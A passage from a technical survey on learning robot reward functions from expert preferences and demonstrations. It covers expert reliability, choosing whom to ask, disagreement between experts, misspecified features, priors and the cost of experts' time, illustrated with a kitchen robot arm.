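Calibration also takes an expert's time, and Ghosal and colleagues concede that it may be hard to get someone to adopt an artificial reward. If several experts want the same thing and answer the same pairs, the system can compare their reliability without calibration. Suppose the better trip's reward is higher by the same amount in every pair, and one expert chooses it 88% of the time and another 62%. The first expert's β is then about four times the second's, although the system can't determine either value from these answers alone.

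### Experts who know different parts of the task

A single β per person assumes that the person is equally good at judging everything. A cook may judge a trip past the stove well and a trip through the dining room badly, while a waiter does the reverse. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, use their title for the difficulty that reliability depends on both the person and the question. They replace the number β with a function of the two trajectories being compared:

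β(ξ₁, ξ₂) = a · exp(−‖b([g(ξ₁), g(ξ₂)] − c)‖²)

Here g extracts the aspect of a trajectory that expertise depends on, such as where it takes place. The centre c is the person's speciality, b sets how narrow that speciality is, and a is the person's reliability at c. The function is a bell curve, so reliability falls the further a question is from the speciality.

Suppose g is the position of a trip, with the stove at 0.25 and the dining room at 0.75. The cook's speciality is two trips at 0.25, the waiter's is two trips at 0.75, a is 1 and b is 2. When one trip is better by 2, the cook picks it 88% of the time if both are at the stove and 57% of the time if both are in the dining room. With one trip in each place, the cook and the waiter each pick the better trip only about 68% of the time.

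Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied the problem on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The learner was PEBBLE, the preference-learning method used as a baseline in several of the earlier experiments, and it learned from four artificial teachers with different specialities. They compared picking a teacher at random with picking the one most reliable on the pair being judged.

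They also varied how the system chose pairs of trajectories. The usual rule picks pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Another picks similar trajectories, so that both are more likely to fall within one teacher's speciality. A hybrid rule picks pairs of similar trajectories on which the copies still disagree. The table gives the average final score over five runs, with the standard deviation.

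| Choice of teacher | Choice of pair | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Matching questions to teachers made a very large difference to walking. The balancing scores varied so much between runs that five runs are weak evidence, and the differences between the rules for choosing pairs are mostly too small to interpret. Choosing pairs by similarity alone seems to have hurt balancing, possibly because two nearly identical trajectories give a teacher little to judge.

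The experiment measured how much a system loses by ignoring specialities, but the program didn't have to find them, because it could look up each teacher's exact reliability for every pair. With real experts, it would have to estimate how each person's reliability varies across pairs, which takes many more calibration answers than estimating one number per person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest looking at how much a person's answers to similar questions vary, but report that early attempts at a solution were difficult. An expert's job may provide a reasonable first guess at c.

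### Choosing whom to ask

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that always asking the most reliable person can be wasteful. If someone never errs, their choice shows which option is better but not by how much. A less reliable person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, so how often they err shows the size of the gap.

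Suppose the system already knows that trip A is better, and considers it equally likely that the lead is 0.5 or 2. The information it can expect from one answer is:

| Reliability (β) | Chance of choosing A if the lead is 0.5 | Chance if the lead is 2 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 0.07 bits |
| 2 | 73% | 98% | 0.11 bits |
| 8 | 98% | Almost 100% | 0.01 bits |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

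In their method, the system draws a pair at random, calculates how accurate each person's answer would make its belief on average, and asks the person with the highest result. They tested it on restaurant recommendations with three features (cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant suited vegans) and 21 simulated people with β values from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, their system learned the weights more accurately than one that always asked the most reliable person. Their system asked reliable people first to find out which options were better, then less reliable people to find out by how much.

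This result depends on drawing the pairs at random. If the system can choose the pair, it can ask a reliable expert about a trade-off, such as whether 2 more units of distance from the stove are worth 1 less from the person. The answer shows whether the stove's weight is more than half the person's, and a few such questions can narrow down the ratio even if the expert makes no mistakes. The restaurant experiment also assumed that the system knew every β exactly. Overestimating β would be damaging here, because the system infers the size of the gap from how often people err.

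Cost is often a better reason to ask someone less reliable. One answer from a person who is right 99% of the time is worth about thirty from a person who is right 60% of the time, so the less reliable person is the better buy only if the specialist charges more than about thirty times as much per answer. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023, since updated) adds such costs. At each step, its system either acts, which earns a reward it cannot see, or pays to ask a particular person to compare two outcomes.

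In the main example, a system recommends conferences whose papers a reader should follow. A paper's relevance is 8 if it is about applications, 5 if it presents a benchmark and 1 if it is theoretical, but the system isn't given these values. It can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. All three answer for free, but the second would rank an application paper above a theoretical one only 52% of the time, so asking either of the first two is nearly useless.

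Barnett and colleagues' method chooses the best person to ask for the next question only. Freedman and colleagues' method plans several steps ahead, so it can weigh asking a question against the reward it could earn in the meantime. It did better than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, and it did better when it could choose whom to ask than when it could only decide whether to ask. They also applied it to evaluating COVID-19 vaccines, where the "teachers" were medical tests that differed in price and accuracy.

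Their system can estimate β from people's choices instead of needing it in advance. It is still limited to a small set of possible rewards and uses one β per person for the whole task, so it doesn't solve the problem of the cook and the waiter.

Treating all the experts as one average person is a risky alternative. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that a single β cannot represent a mixed group. Suppose half the answers come from people who always pick the better trip and half from people who guess. The group is right 75% of the time, however large the better trip's lead in reward. A β of 1.1 matches this figure when the lead is 1 but predicts 96% when the lead is 3. Errors on easy questions would then be more common than the model predicts, and the system could change the reward to explain them.

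### Poor skill or an unusual goal?

All of these methods for choosing people rely on telling a mistake from a preference, which is harder when the person demonstrates the task. If the cook keeps steering the arm close to people, the cook may be clumsy with the controls or may want a short route. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate skill and goals together:

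P(w, β | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w, β) × P(w, β)

The system lists combinations of weights and reliability, and after each demonstration it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one. An expert here is someone whose actions serve their own goals well, whatever those goals are.

The two explanations can be hard to separate. Suppose the cook passes close to people in four trips out of five. The cook may be skilled with an unusual goal, and would then pass close 88% of the time, or clumsy with an ordinary goal, and would then do so 38% of the time. The observed trips are about 5.7 times as likely under the first explanation. But if ordinary goals are nine times as common as unusual ones and the two levels of skill are equally common, the second explanation becomes more probable, by about 1.6 to 1. The conclusion therefore depends on what the system assumed about people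 before it watched them.

In simulations, a person steered a mobile robot through areas with different traffic rules. The system could usually identify low, medium or high skill after five trips, but needed about 15 to estimate the goals well. When it assumed the wrong level of skill, regret (the reward lost by acting on the estimate) was about 100 times as high. The researchers always picked a level from the wrong group, so this figure reflects a serious misjudgement, and an ordinary error would do less harm.

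The method also performed worse when the person's true goals and skill weren't on the list, with regret about six times as high. Searching over continuous values instead of a list reduced regret but took about four times as long to compute.

The researchers then used recordings of six real people, who had drawn the preferred roads and forbidden areas on a warehouse plan and then steered a robot across it once. Two of them drove similarly. User 02 took 130 steps, 110 of them on preferred roads, and user 07 took 132, with 98 on preferred roads. Each went the wrong way along a road 15 times, and neither entered a forbidden area. Yet the system rated user 02 fairly skilled and user 07 much less skilled.

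User 07's trip could have come from a skilled driver who didn't care about the roads or an unskilled driver who didn't care about the forbidden areas. The reported estimate averaged these two explanations, so it matched neither. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues could not check which explanation was right because nobody knew the users' real goals.

More trips with the same controls might not rule out either explanation. The system could instead measure skill separately by giving the person a known goal and seeing how well they steer towards it. It could also ask the person to compare two trips, since someone who steers badly can still pick the better one.

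### Training people to answer as the model assumes

A person can also seem unreliable because the system has misunderstood what they are judging. Suppose one clip shows the arm waiting in a safe corner, and another shows it setting off on the best route, which briefly passes the stove. The cook will prefer the first clip if they are comparing what happens within each clip, but the second if they are comparing the quality of the arm's decisions.

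The usual model assumes that an expert prefers the clip with the higher total reward, which researchers call its partial return. The alternative model assumes that the expert prefers the clip with less regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For example, winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing, but under the regret model buying the ticket was a mistake either way.

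In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer so that their choices fit a preference model. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game, with points for coins and for reaching a destination, and then compared clips of it. Each experiment had one group for the partial return model, one for the regret model and a control group.

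In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. Each group had 39 to 43 people. Both displays brought people's choices significantly closer to the intended model, and for most amounts of data, the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often. The displays require the true reward function, so this experiment could only show that people's answers can be shifted.

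The second experiment trained groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, with worked examples and feedback, and then removed the numbers. People's choices again moved significantly towards the intended model. However, the rewards learned from the choices of people trained in partial return performed poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the partial-return model, under which different rewards can explain the same choices. For example, adding a point to every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, but it can make driving around forever more rewarding than arriving. So even answers that fit the model perfectly don't guarantee a good reward function.

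The third experiment changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the partial-return wording had a small but significant effect on choices, while the regret wording had no significant effect. Both wordings led to better learned rewards.

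An expert would usually have to learn the method on a practice task before applying it to the real one. When people trained on the driving game judged a space game with different rules, training in partial return still shifted their choices, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game exhausted people, who also reported more trouble concentrating. But rewards learned from both trained groups still led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from the control group.

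The effect of wording was also hard to predict. In a version of the driving game with tunnels that led to random places, neither question significantly shifted choices towards its intended model. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted them towards the regret model instead.

In the space game, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial-return model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return. A busy specialist who already judges decisions may need no training if the learner assumes regret. Regret is harder to compute, but the computer does the extra work. All of these experiments used small games with known rules, and none involved practising experts.

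### When experts disagree

Freedman and colleagues note that in three projects that trained language models on human choices, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Those projects still treated all the answers as if they came from one person.

The rate of disagreement doesn't show whether people made mistakes or wanted different things. If two people have the same values and each independently picks the better answer with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). They would disagree on 23% of questions if each were right 87% of the time, and on about 37% if each were right 76% of the time. Two people who made no mistakes but had different values could disagree just as often.

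Asking each person some questions twice helps to show whether two people disagree because of random errors or different values. If random errors explain the disagreement, each person will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict the other. If two cooks disagree on 30% of pairs but each repeats their own earlier answer 95% of the time, random errors can't be the main cause. Random errors should also occur mostly when the two options are about equally good, while cooks with different values can disagree even when both find the choice easy.

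A stable disagreement may still come from a false belief. One cook may let the plastic handle pass close to the stove because she thinks it can stand the heat, and another because he doesn't mind replacing it. Evidence that it can't stand the heat should change only the first cook's answer. Asking the cooks for their reasons can reveal this difference.

An expert's answers may also depend on what the expert thinks they will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. For example, a cook who takes short cuts might still reject them when training a robot.

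Barnett and colleagues assume that everyone they ask has the same underlying reward, and so do Freedman and colleagues. If that is false, their formulas treat a minority's values as mistakes. Suppose three cooks care most about the stove and one cares most about people. If a system estimates each cook's β on the assumption that they share a reward, the fourth cook will appear unreliable. That cook's answers will then get less weight, which will make them appear even less reliable.

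Giving each cook a separate reward function avoids this, but the system can then no longer pool the cooks' answers and needs more from each. Where the cooks agree on the signs of the weights, fixing those signs for everyone would leave only the sizes to learn separately. If the robot has only one kitchen to work in, somebody must still decide whose sizes to use. Freedman and colleagues leave that decision to social choice theory, the study of how to combine a group's preferences. A higher β does not justify giving one cook's values more weight than another's.

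## What happens when the expert's knowledge is wrong or incomplete?

A cook who answers every comparison carefully may still have told the system something false before the first question, or left something out.

### The price of a wrong prior

Suppose again that one candidate reward function depends only on distance from the stove and the other only on distance from the person. The second is correct, but an expert's statement has led the system to treat the first as 99 times more probable. The user then answers questions on which the candidates disagree, and each answer has an 80% chance of favouring the correct one. An answer that favours the correct candidate multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an answer that favours the other divides them by 4.

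Each answer adds, on average, (0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4, or about 0.83, to the logarithm of the odds. That logarithm starts at −ln 99, or about −4.6, so the evidence balances the prior after an average of 4.6/0.83 ≈ 5.5 answers. If the prior odds were 9,999 to 1 against, about a hundred times stronger, it would take about 11 answers, only twice as many.

The wait is slightly longer because each answer multiplies or divides the odds by four. Three more right answers than wrong ones multiply the odds by only 64, which is not enough to overcome 99 to 1. The user needs a lead of four, which takes 6.7 answers on average.

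| Prior odds against the truth | Answers for the average evidence to balance the prior | Average answers until the odds are even or better | Information gain of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 bits |
| 9 to 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.10 bits |
| 99 to 1 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.012 bits |
| 9,999 to 1 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 0.0001 bits |
| Truth has zero probability | Never | Never | 0 bits |

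The counts in the table assume that the system keeps asking questions. If it stops when a question's information gain falls below 0.05 bits, it will ask this question at prior odds of 9 to 1 but not at 99 to 1. The stronger prior then does more harm than just requiring a few extra answers, because the user never gets to give the answers that would correct it.

A moderate prior protects against the expert's mistakes, and if the expert is right, starting at odds of 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1 requires only a few more answers from the user. The odds should match how often this expert's statements of this kind are true, so 9 to 1 suits an expert who is right nine times in ten. Designers should assign zero probability only to rewards they would reject whatever the user said, such as one that favours pointing the blade at people.

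### When every candidate is wrong

The neural networks that began with false rules and the systems that began with reversed formulas or weak demonstrations could all recover, because the true reward was still among those they could learn. A system can't recover this way if the expert has left out a needed feature.

Suppose the cook cares only about where the blade points, and the system has no feature for that. It still has the stove candidate and the person candidate. In every pair, one trip leads by 2 on distance from the stove and the other leads by 2 on distance from the person. If the blade's direction is unrelated to both distances, each of the cook's choices is equally likely to favor either candidate.

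Even so, one candidate usually gains a lead by chance. With β at 1, after 16 answers the system assigns at least 98% probability to one of the two wrong candidates about 80% of the time. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the typical gap between the two candidates keeps growing.

Even the leading candidate fits the answers poorly, which is the warning sign. It matches about 60% of them on average, but would match about 88% if it were correct. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit because it only measures how probable each candidate is relative to the others.

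### Noticing that the candidates don't fit

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed a check for physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm while it is moving. Someone who wants the arm lower will usually push it straight down. If the push lowers the arm but mostly goes sideways, the person probably wanted something else. The method works as follows:

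1. The robot calculates how the push would alter the rest of its trip, and how much each known feature would change.
2. It finds the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates β from the difference in effort: β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)). Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest one, and k is the number of components in a push.
4. It converts β into a probability that the known features explain the push, and changes the weights less if that probability is low.

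Suppose a push has two components and the robot's only feature is height above the table. The cook pushes 3 units down and 4 units sideways to move the arm away from her body. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered it just as much, so β is 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If she had pushed 3 units down and only 0.5 sideways, β would have been 4. The robot should learn much more about height from the second push than from the first.

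To set up the fourth step, the researchers needed examples of pushes with known intentions. They asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, such as the cup's angle, then calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the list included it.

Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had no feature for the problem, the new method brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target than a method that learned from every push in full. When it did have the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a push about the cup's angle keeps the robot from learning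 the wrong thing, but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations. Their system estimates the weights and β together:

P(w, β | ξ) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w · Φ(ξ′)) × P(w, β)

The sum covers 1,500 other trips that the person could have demonstrated. The weight vector always has length 1, so β values are comparable between candidate sets of weights. If the most probable β is low for every candidate, none of them explains the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask what the person meant.

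Twelve people guided a real arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot knew three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers tried four cases:

| What people demonstrated | Was there a feature for it? | What the system concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the correct weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
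| Keeping away from their own body | No | Low β for every candidate |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for the laptop after some demonstrations |
| Staying close to the table | Yes | Unclear after one demonstration, correct after all 12 |

In the third case, some people moved the cup away from themselves and the laptop at the same time, so the robot learned the wrong lesson with high confidence. Its confidence fell when the system combined all 12 demonstrations, because other people had kept the cup away from their body without avoiding the laptop. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal a missing feature that is not apparent from one demonstration.

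The fourth case was nearly a false alarm. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best possible trip lowered the cup straight to the table and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot had the feature they were demonstrating, but the designer's formula for it did not match what they meant by "close to the table."

A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues similarly could not always tell poor skill from an unusual goal. Asking for comparisons helps here too. If the cook answers a repeated question the same way 95% of the time, but the best candidate predicts only 60% of her answers, carelessness can't be the main problem.

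More flexible reward functions don't remove the difficulty. Bobu and colleagues point out that a larger set of candidate reward functions is more likely to contain a wrong one that happens to fit what the person did, so the system needs more varied input to detect that something is missing.

### Teaching the missing feature

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a robot fill the gap it has detected by asking for feature traces that start where the feature is strongest. To teach the danger of a blade pointing at someone, the cook would start with the knife aimed at the person and slowly turn it away.

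A trace of 31 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 31 × 30/2 = 465 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. A neural network learns to measure the feature from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature's value in place of the reward.

The 465 pairs give less information than 465 separate answers would, because the order of the 30 neighbouring pairs implies the order of all the others. Another term in the loss encourages every trace to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If a trace starts with the feature only half present, the person can give a percentage instead.

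When the network is ready, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0. It then updates the weight using the push it couldn't explain, so the cook doesn't have to repeat the correction.

The researchers first tested traces from an expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked. Four traces were enough for simple features such as distance from a laptop, but a feature involving the space between two objects needed more. The network also learned poorly when given both positions and orientations, because the two were correlated in the traces. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other, which required someone to know which kind of measurement mattered.

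Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than the expert's, although with 12 people a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether a cook would realise that the missing feature is the direction of the blade.

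These features helped more reliably when the robot had fewer to learn. In one set of tests, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. With the new feature, it learned a more accurate reward than a neural network did from expert demonstrations, even when the feature came from the novices. When the robot started with no features, the expert's features still gave an advantage, but the novices' did not reliably help.

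The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, since the rival network learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm. But the novices also had help, because an expert supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on their features. The safest conclusion is that a person can add one missing feature to an otherwise sound list. Building the whole list from rough traces is harder because the errors in each feature combine.

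### When measurements can correct the expert

Many experts have beliefs that can be tested, such as a materials scientist who thinks one molecule is more stable than another, which an experiment or a simulation can check. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (Huang, Filstroff and colleagues, 2022) shows how a system can use such beliefs without having to keep relying on them if they turn out to be wrong.

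Bayesian optimisation finds the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money. A statistical model predicts the result of every possible test, and the system runs the most promising one and updates the model with the result. Huang and colleagues first ask the expert to compare pairs of settings, chosen by information gain. A neural network then learns the expert's belief from the answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

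The same network then learns to predict the measurements. Its inner layers are shared between the two tasks, but each task has its own output layer. This division matters because comparisons show the shape of the expert's belief but not its scale, such as how many units of energy separate two molecules. The loss after measurement number j is

loss = (αʲ⁻¹ × disagreement with the expert + disagreement with the measurements) / (αʲ⁻¹ + 1)

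In the experiments, α was 0.95. The expert's share of the weight falls from half at the first measurement to about 7% by the fiftieth, and the measurements have the rest. A mistaken belief therefore loses influence even if nobody notices that it is wrong.

To create imperfect experts, the researchers added random distortions to four standard test functions. The simulated experts answered 100 comparisons with 50% to 90% accuracy, followed by 50 measurements. When the experts were at least 60% accurate, the final result was at least as good as without them, and most of the benefit came early. Experts with 80% accuracy made the search anywhere from no faster to 25 times as fast, depending on the function.

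An expert who was right 50% of the time made the results worse than having no expert. That expert's answers were uninformative overall, but an expert with a firmly mistaken theory could be wrong more often than right. Huang and colleagues did not test experts with accuracy below 50%.

Eight students also looked at plots of each function for two minutes and then answered 25 comparisons from memory. Their average accuracy was between 70% and 77%, depending on the function, and their answers clearly sped up the search. But the students had seen the correct answer and partly forgotten it, whereas a specialist's errors may come from a false belief, which would bias many answers in the same direction.

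Nikitin and Kaski (2021), in *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, use data to weigh an expert's rules instead of comparisons. The idea came from work with a telecom company, whose maintenance experts could explain their rules of thumb for predicting faults. When the model makes a wrong prediction, an expert writes a rule that would have given the right one. The system then learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples and combines the rules with the original model:

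prediction = α × original model + (1 − α) × weighted rules

In one test, ten people wrote rules for classifying product reviews as positive or negative, to help a model trained on film reviews. The combined system did better on most of the 25 product topics than the original model or one given only the correct labels. It worked well when the rules had about 15% of the weight (α of about 0.85), so people's rules of thumb were most useful as a supplement to the data.

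### What can take the place of a measurement?

Researchers can measure a molecule and find that it is less stable than the expert thought, but they can't measure whether the cook is wrong to want the knife farther from the stove. If the system treats the cook's stated preference as a mistake, it must rely on other evidence about what the cook wants.

Part of the problem disappears if the expert states facts and preferences separately. Someone with a thermometer can test whether the plastic handle gets hot enough to soften within 20 centimetres of the stove. But if the cook combines that belief with a preference in a single weight on distance from the stove, no measurement can correct it.

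Experts also make claims about other people's preferences, which can be tested against those people's choices. For example, to test the claim that the soup can is irrelevant to most cooks, the system can show a cook five pairs of trips. The two trips in each pair differ only in their distance from the can, by 2. If the can's weight is 0, the cook will choose the nearer trip all five times, or the farther trip all five times, with a probability of about 6%. If the weight is 1, that probability is about 53%. One cook's answers are only weak evidence, but answers from a dozen cooks would be strong evidence.

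The designers have to reserve some questions for this purpose. A system that selects questions by information gain won't ask about the soup can, because it already treats the expert's knowledge as correct. It could choose one question in ten at random, or use that question to test one of the expert's most confident statements.

When the expert is also the user, the system can check her knowledge only by comparing her different kinds of judgement with each other. It could compare what the cook said in advance with which of two trips she chooses, and with how she judges the robot's behaviour after working beside it for a week. The last judgement is the best candidate for the standard, because by then she has experienced what she was asked to imagine. But it takes the longest to get, and her preferences may have changed during the week.

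A reward function can predict the cook's held-back answers correctly and still make the robot behave badly. The robot arm that folded itself up and spun in Tien and colleagues' experiments was following a reward function that easily passed this test. The held-back questions need to include unfamiliar situations, particularly those the robot creates when it pursues the learned reward.

### How much does an expert's confidence mean?

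The strength of a prior often depends on how sure the expert sounds. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) found that people tend to be overconfident, especially on difficult questions. Weather forecasters, who state probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained, were an exception.

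Overconfidence can leave errors uncorrected even when the expert is usually right. Suppose a cook claims to be 99% sure of each statement but is right 90% of the time, and the system asks a question only when the expected information gain exceeds 0.05 bits. If the system uses the 99% figure, it won't ask about any of these statements, and one in ten will remain wrong. If it uses 90% instead, it will ask and could correct most of the errors.

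*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure, but the two psychologists agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

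Some evidence suggests that confidence can be informative. In the feature-teaching study by Bobu and colleagues, the people who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. But this was a group of 12 people who had just practised on another feature and seen how well they had taught it, which is the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

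The two conditions can hold for one part of a job and not for another. A cook sees within minutes whether a handle has softened, so she has had years of feedback on her judgement about heat. But she may never have seen a serious knife accident, so she may have had little chance to learn which near misses are dangerous. She may know even less about what her colleagues want from a robot that none of them has used.

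The system could use a short test to set a separate prior for each kind of statement. Before it relies on her view of her colleagues' preferences, she could predict their choices on 20 pairs of trips and say how sure she is of each prediction. If she is 95% sure on average but gets 16 right, her record supports odds of about 4 to 1 rather than the 19 to 1 implied by her confidence. Twenty predictions give only a rough estimate, and she may be less accurate on harder pairs. Her statements about hot plastic could still warrant much higher odds.

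## Do the savings hold up with practising experts and real working time?

Collecting and testing an expert's statements takes time. Most studies of preference learning measure effort by counting questions, which is fair only if every question takes equally long and the expert does no work beforehand.

Suppose a cook is teaching a robot a series of kitchen tasks, such as carrying a knife, a hot pan and a tray of glasses. With plain comparisons, each task takes 15 minutes of the cook's time. If the cook first spends 20 minutes explaining which objects matter and which features can never count against a behaviour, each task takes 10 minutes. For a single task, this one-off briefing raises the total from 15 minutes to 30. At four tasks, the total is 60 minutes either way. The briefing saves time from the fifth task onwards, when the total is 70 minutes instead of 75.

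In general, the two routes cost the same when

number of tasks = length of the briefing / time saved per task

If a programmer has to sit with the cook to turn her remarks into features, the briefing takes 40 minutes of working time, and it takes eight tasks to save that much. If her remarks also help with only half the tasks, the average saving falls to 2.5 minutes per task, and it takes sixteen tasks.

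Asking fewer questions can take more time overall, even without a briefing. Suppose the cook's 15 minutes consist of 60 comparisons at 15 seconds each. If asking for reasons halves the number of comparisons but makes each one take 40 seconds, the cook works for 20 minutes. Peng and colleagues found no significant increase in time when people described the important features, but their participants had been told which reward function to follow.

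Expertise can also shorten each question. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians who compare two outcomes for a patient see a short, fixed summary of that patient instead of the full record. They don't need the parts of the record that affect how well a treatment works but not how its outcomes should be traded off. Someone with clinical knowledge must decide what goes into the summary. But if the summary takes 20 seconds to read and the full record takes two minutes, the clinician saves 50 minutes over the same 30 comparisons.

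### Who answered the questions?

A study of "expert preferences" may not include any experts. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) set out to simulate how air taxis would land, so that engineers could test safety systems against realistic traffic. The equivalent model for ordinary aircraft used nine months of radar data with almost 400,000 encounters. No such data existed for air taxis, so the paper proposed asking an expert which of two sets of simulated landings looked more realistic.

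Their reward function had five parameters. They fixed two in advance, a large reward for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards, so that the expert would not waste answers on aircraft that never landed. The other three were penalties for acceleration, for sudden changes in acceleration and for speed near the ground. The signs of these three were known and their sizes had to add up to 1, which left only two numbers to learn.

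About 40 comparisons were enough. The researchers estimated that these would take an expert 15 minutes, but generating each comparison took up to 15 seconds, so the expert could spend up to ten of those minutes waiting for the computer.

All the answers came from a program with a hidden reward function. The experiment therefore shows how many answers the method needs if an expert's judgement fits the model. The method still came close to the true reward when 20% of the answers were wrong, but not at 30%. The experiment doesn't show whether an aviation expert can recognise a realistic landing by a kind of aircraft that is not yet in service. Katz and colleagues do mention that engineers developing the collision-avoidance system ACAS X collected real experts' preferences about the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts.

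*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) also presents a method designed for busy experts. The robot interrupts a person only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds a set threshold. In a driving simulation, it asked fewer questions and drove better than two alternatives. The "expert" in the simulation was a neural network that had been given the task, and participants in the follow-up study took part through a website.

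| Who answered | Examples | What their answers can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that know the true reward | Air-taxi landings, most robot-arm tests | How many answers a method needs if people behave as it assumes | Whether people behave that way, and how long they take |
| Volunteers told the goal | Choosing mushrooms, carrying coffee | Whether people can use the format, and how tiring it is | Whether they could work out and express goals of their own |
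| Patients | The 27 inpatients who judged gambles | Whether a general assumption fits real preferences | How much interview time it would save |
| Practising specialists | Medicinal chemists, clinicians | How consistent trained judgement is, and whether a method suits real work | How much time expertise saves, unless the study also tests a plain method |

### Thirty-five medicinal chemists

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug project should pursue, relying heavily on intuition built up over years. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis over several months. Each question showed two molecules and asked which one the chemist would follow up early in a search for a new drug. The researchers kept the question vague so that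 the chemists would answer quickly and intuitively.

The researchers first ran two pilot rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists. Everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If both options are chosen equally often, these values correspond to agreement on 70% and 66% of pairs. Chemists agreed with their own earlier answers more often, with a kappa of about 0.6, and individuals repeated between 79% and 100% of their choices.

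Random error therefore can't explain all the disagreement, so the chemists probably also had different criteria. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012) found such differences by fitting a separate model to each chemist's decisions. One chemist judged mainly by size and favoured larger molecular fragments, while another judged mainly by polarity.

In the main round, Choung and colleagues showed each pair to only one chemist, which let them cover more molecules. They also treated all 35 chemists as a single person, which limits how accurate the learned score can be. If both options are equally popular, a single ranking can match individual chemists' choices at most (1 + √κ)/2 of the time, where κ is the kappa for agreement between chemists. This limit is about 82% using kappa from the first pilot round and 78% using kappa from the second. Collecting more answers can't raise it, but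 learning separate scores for chemists with different criteria could.

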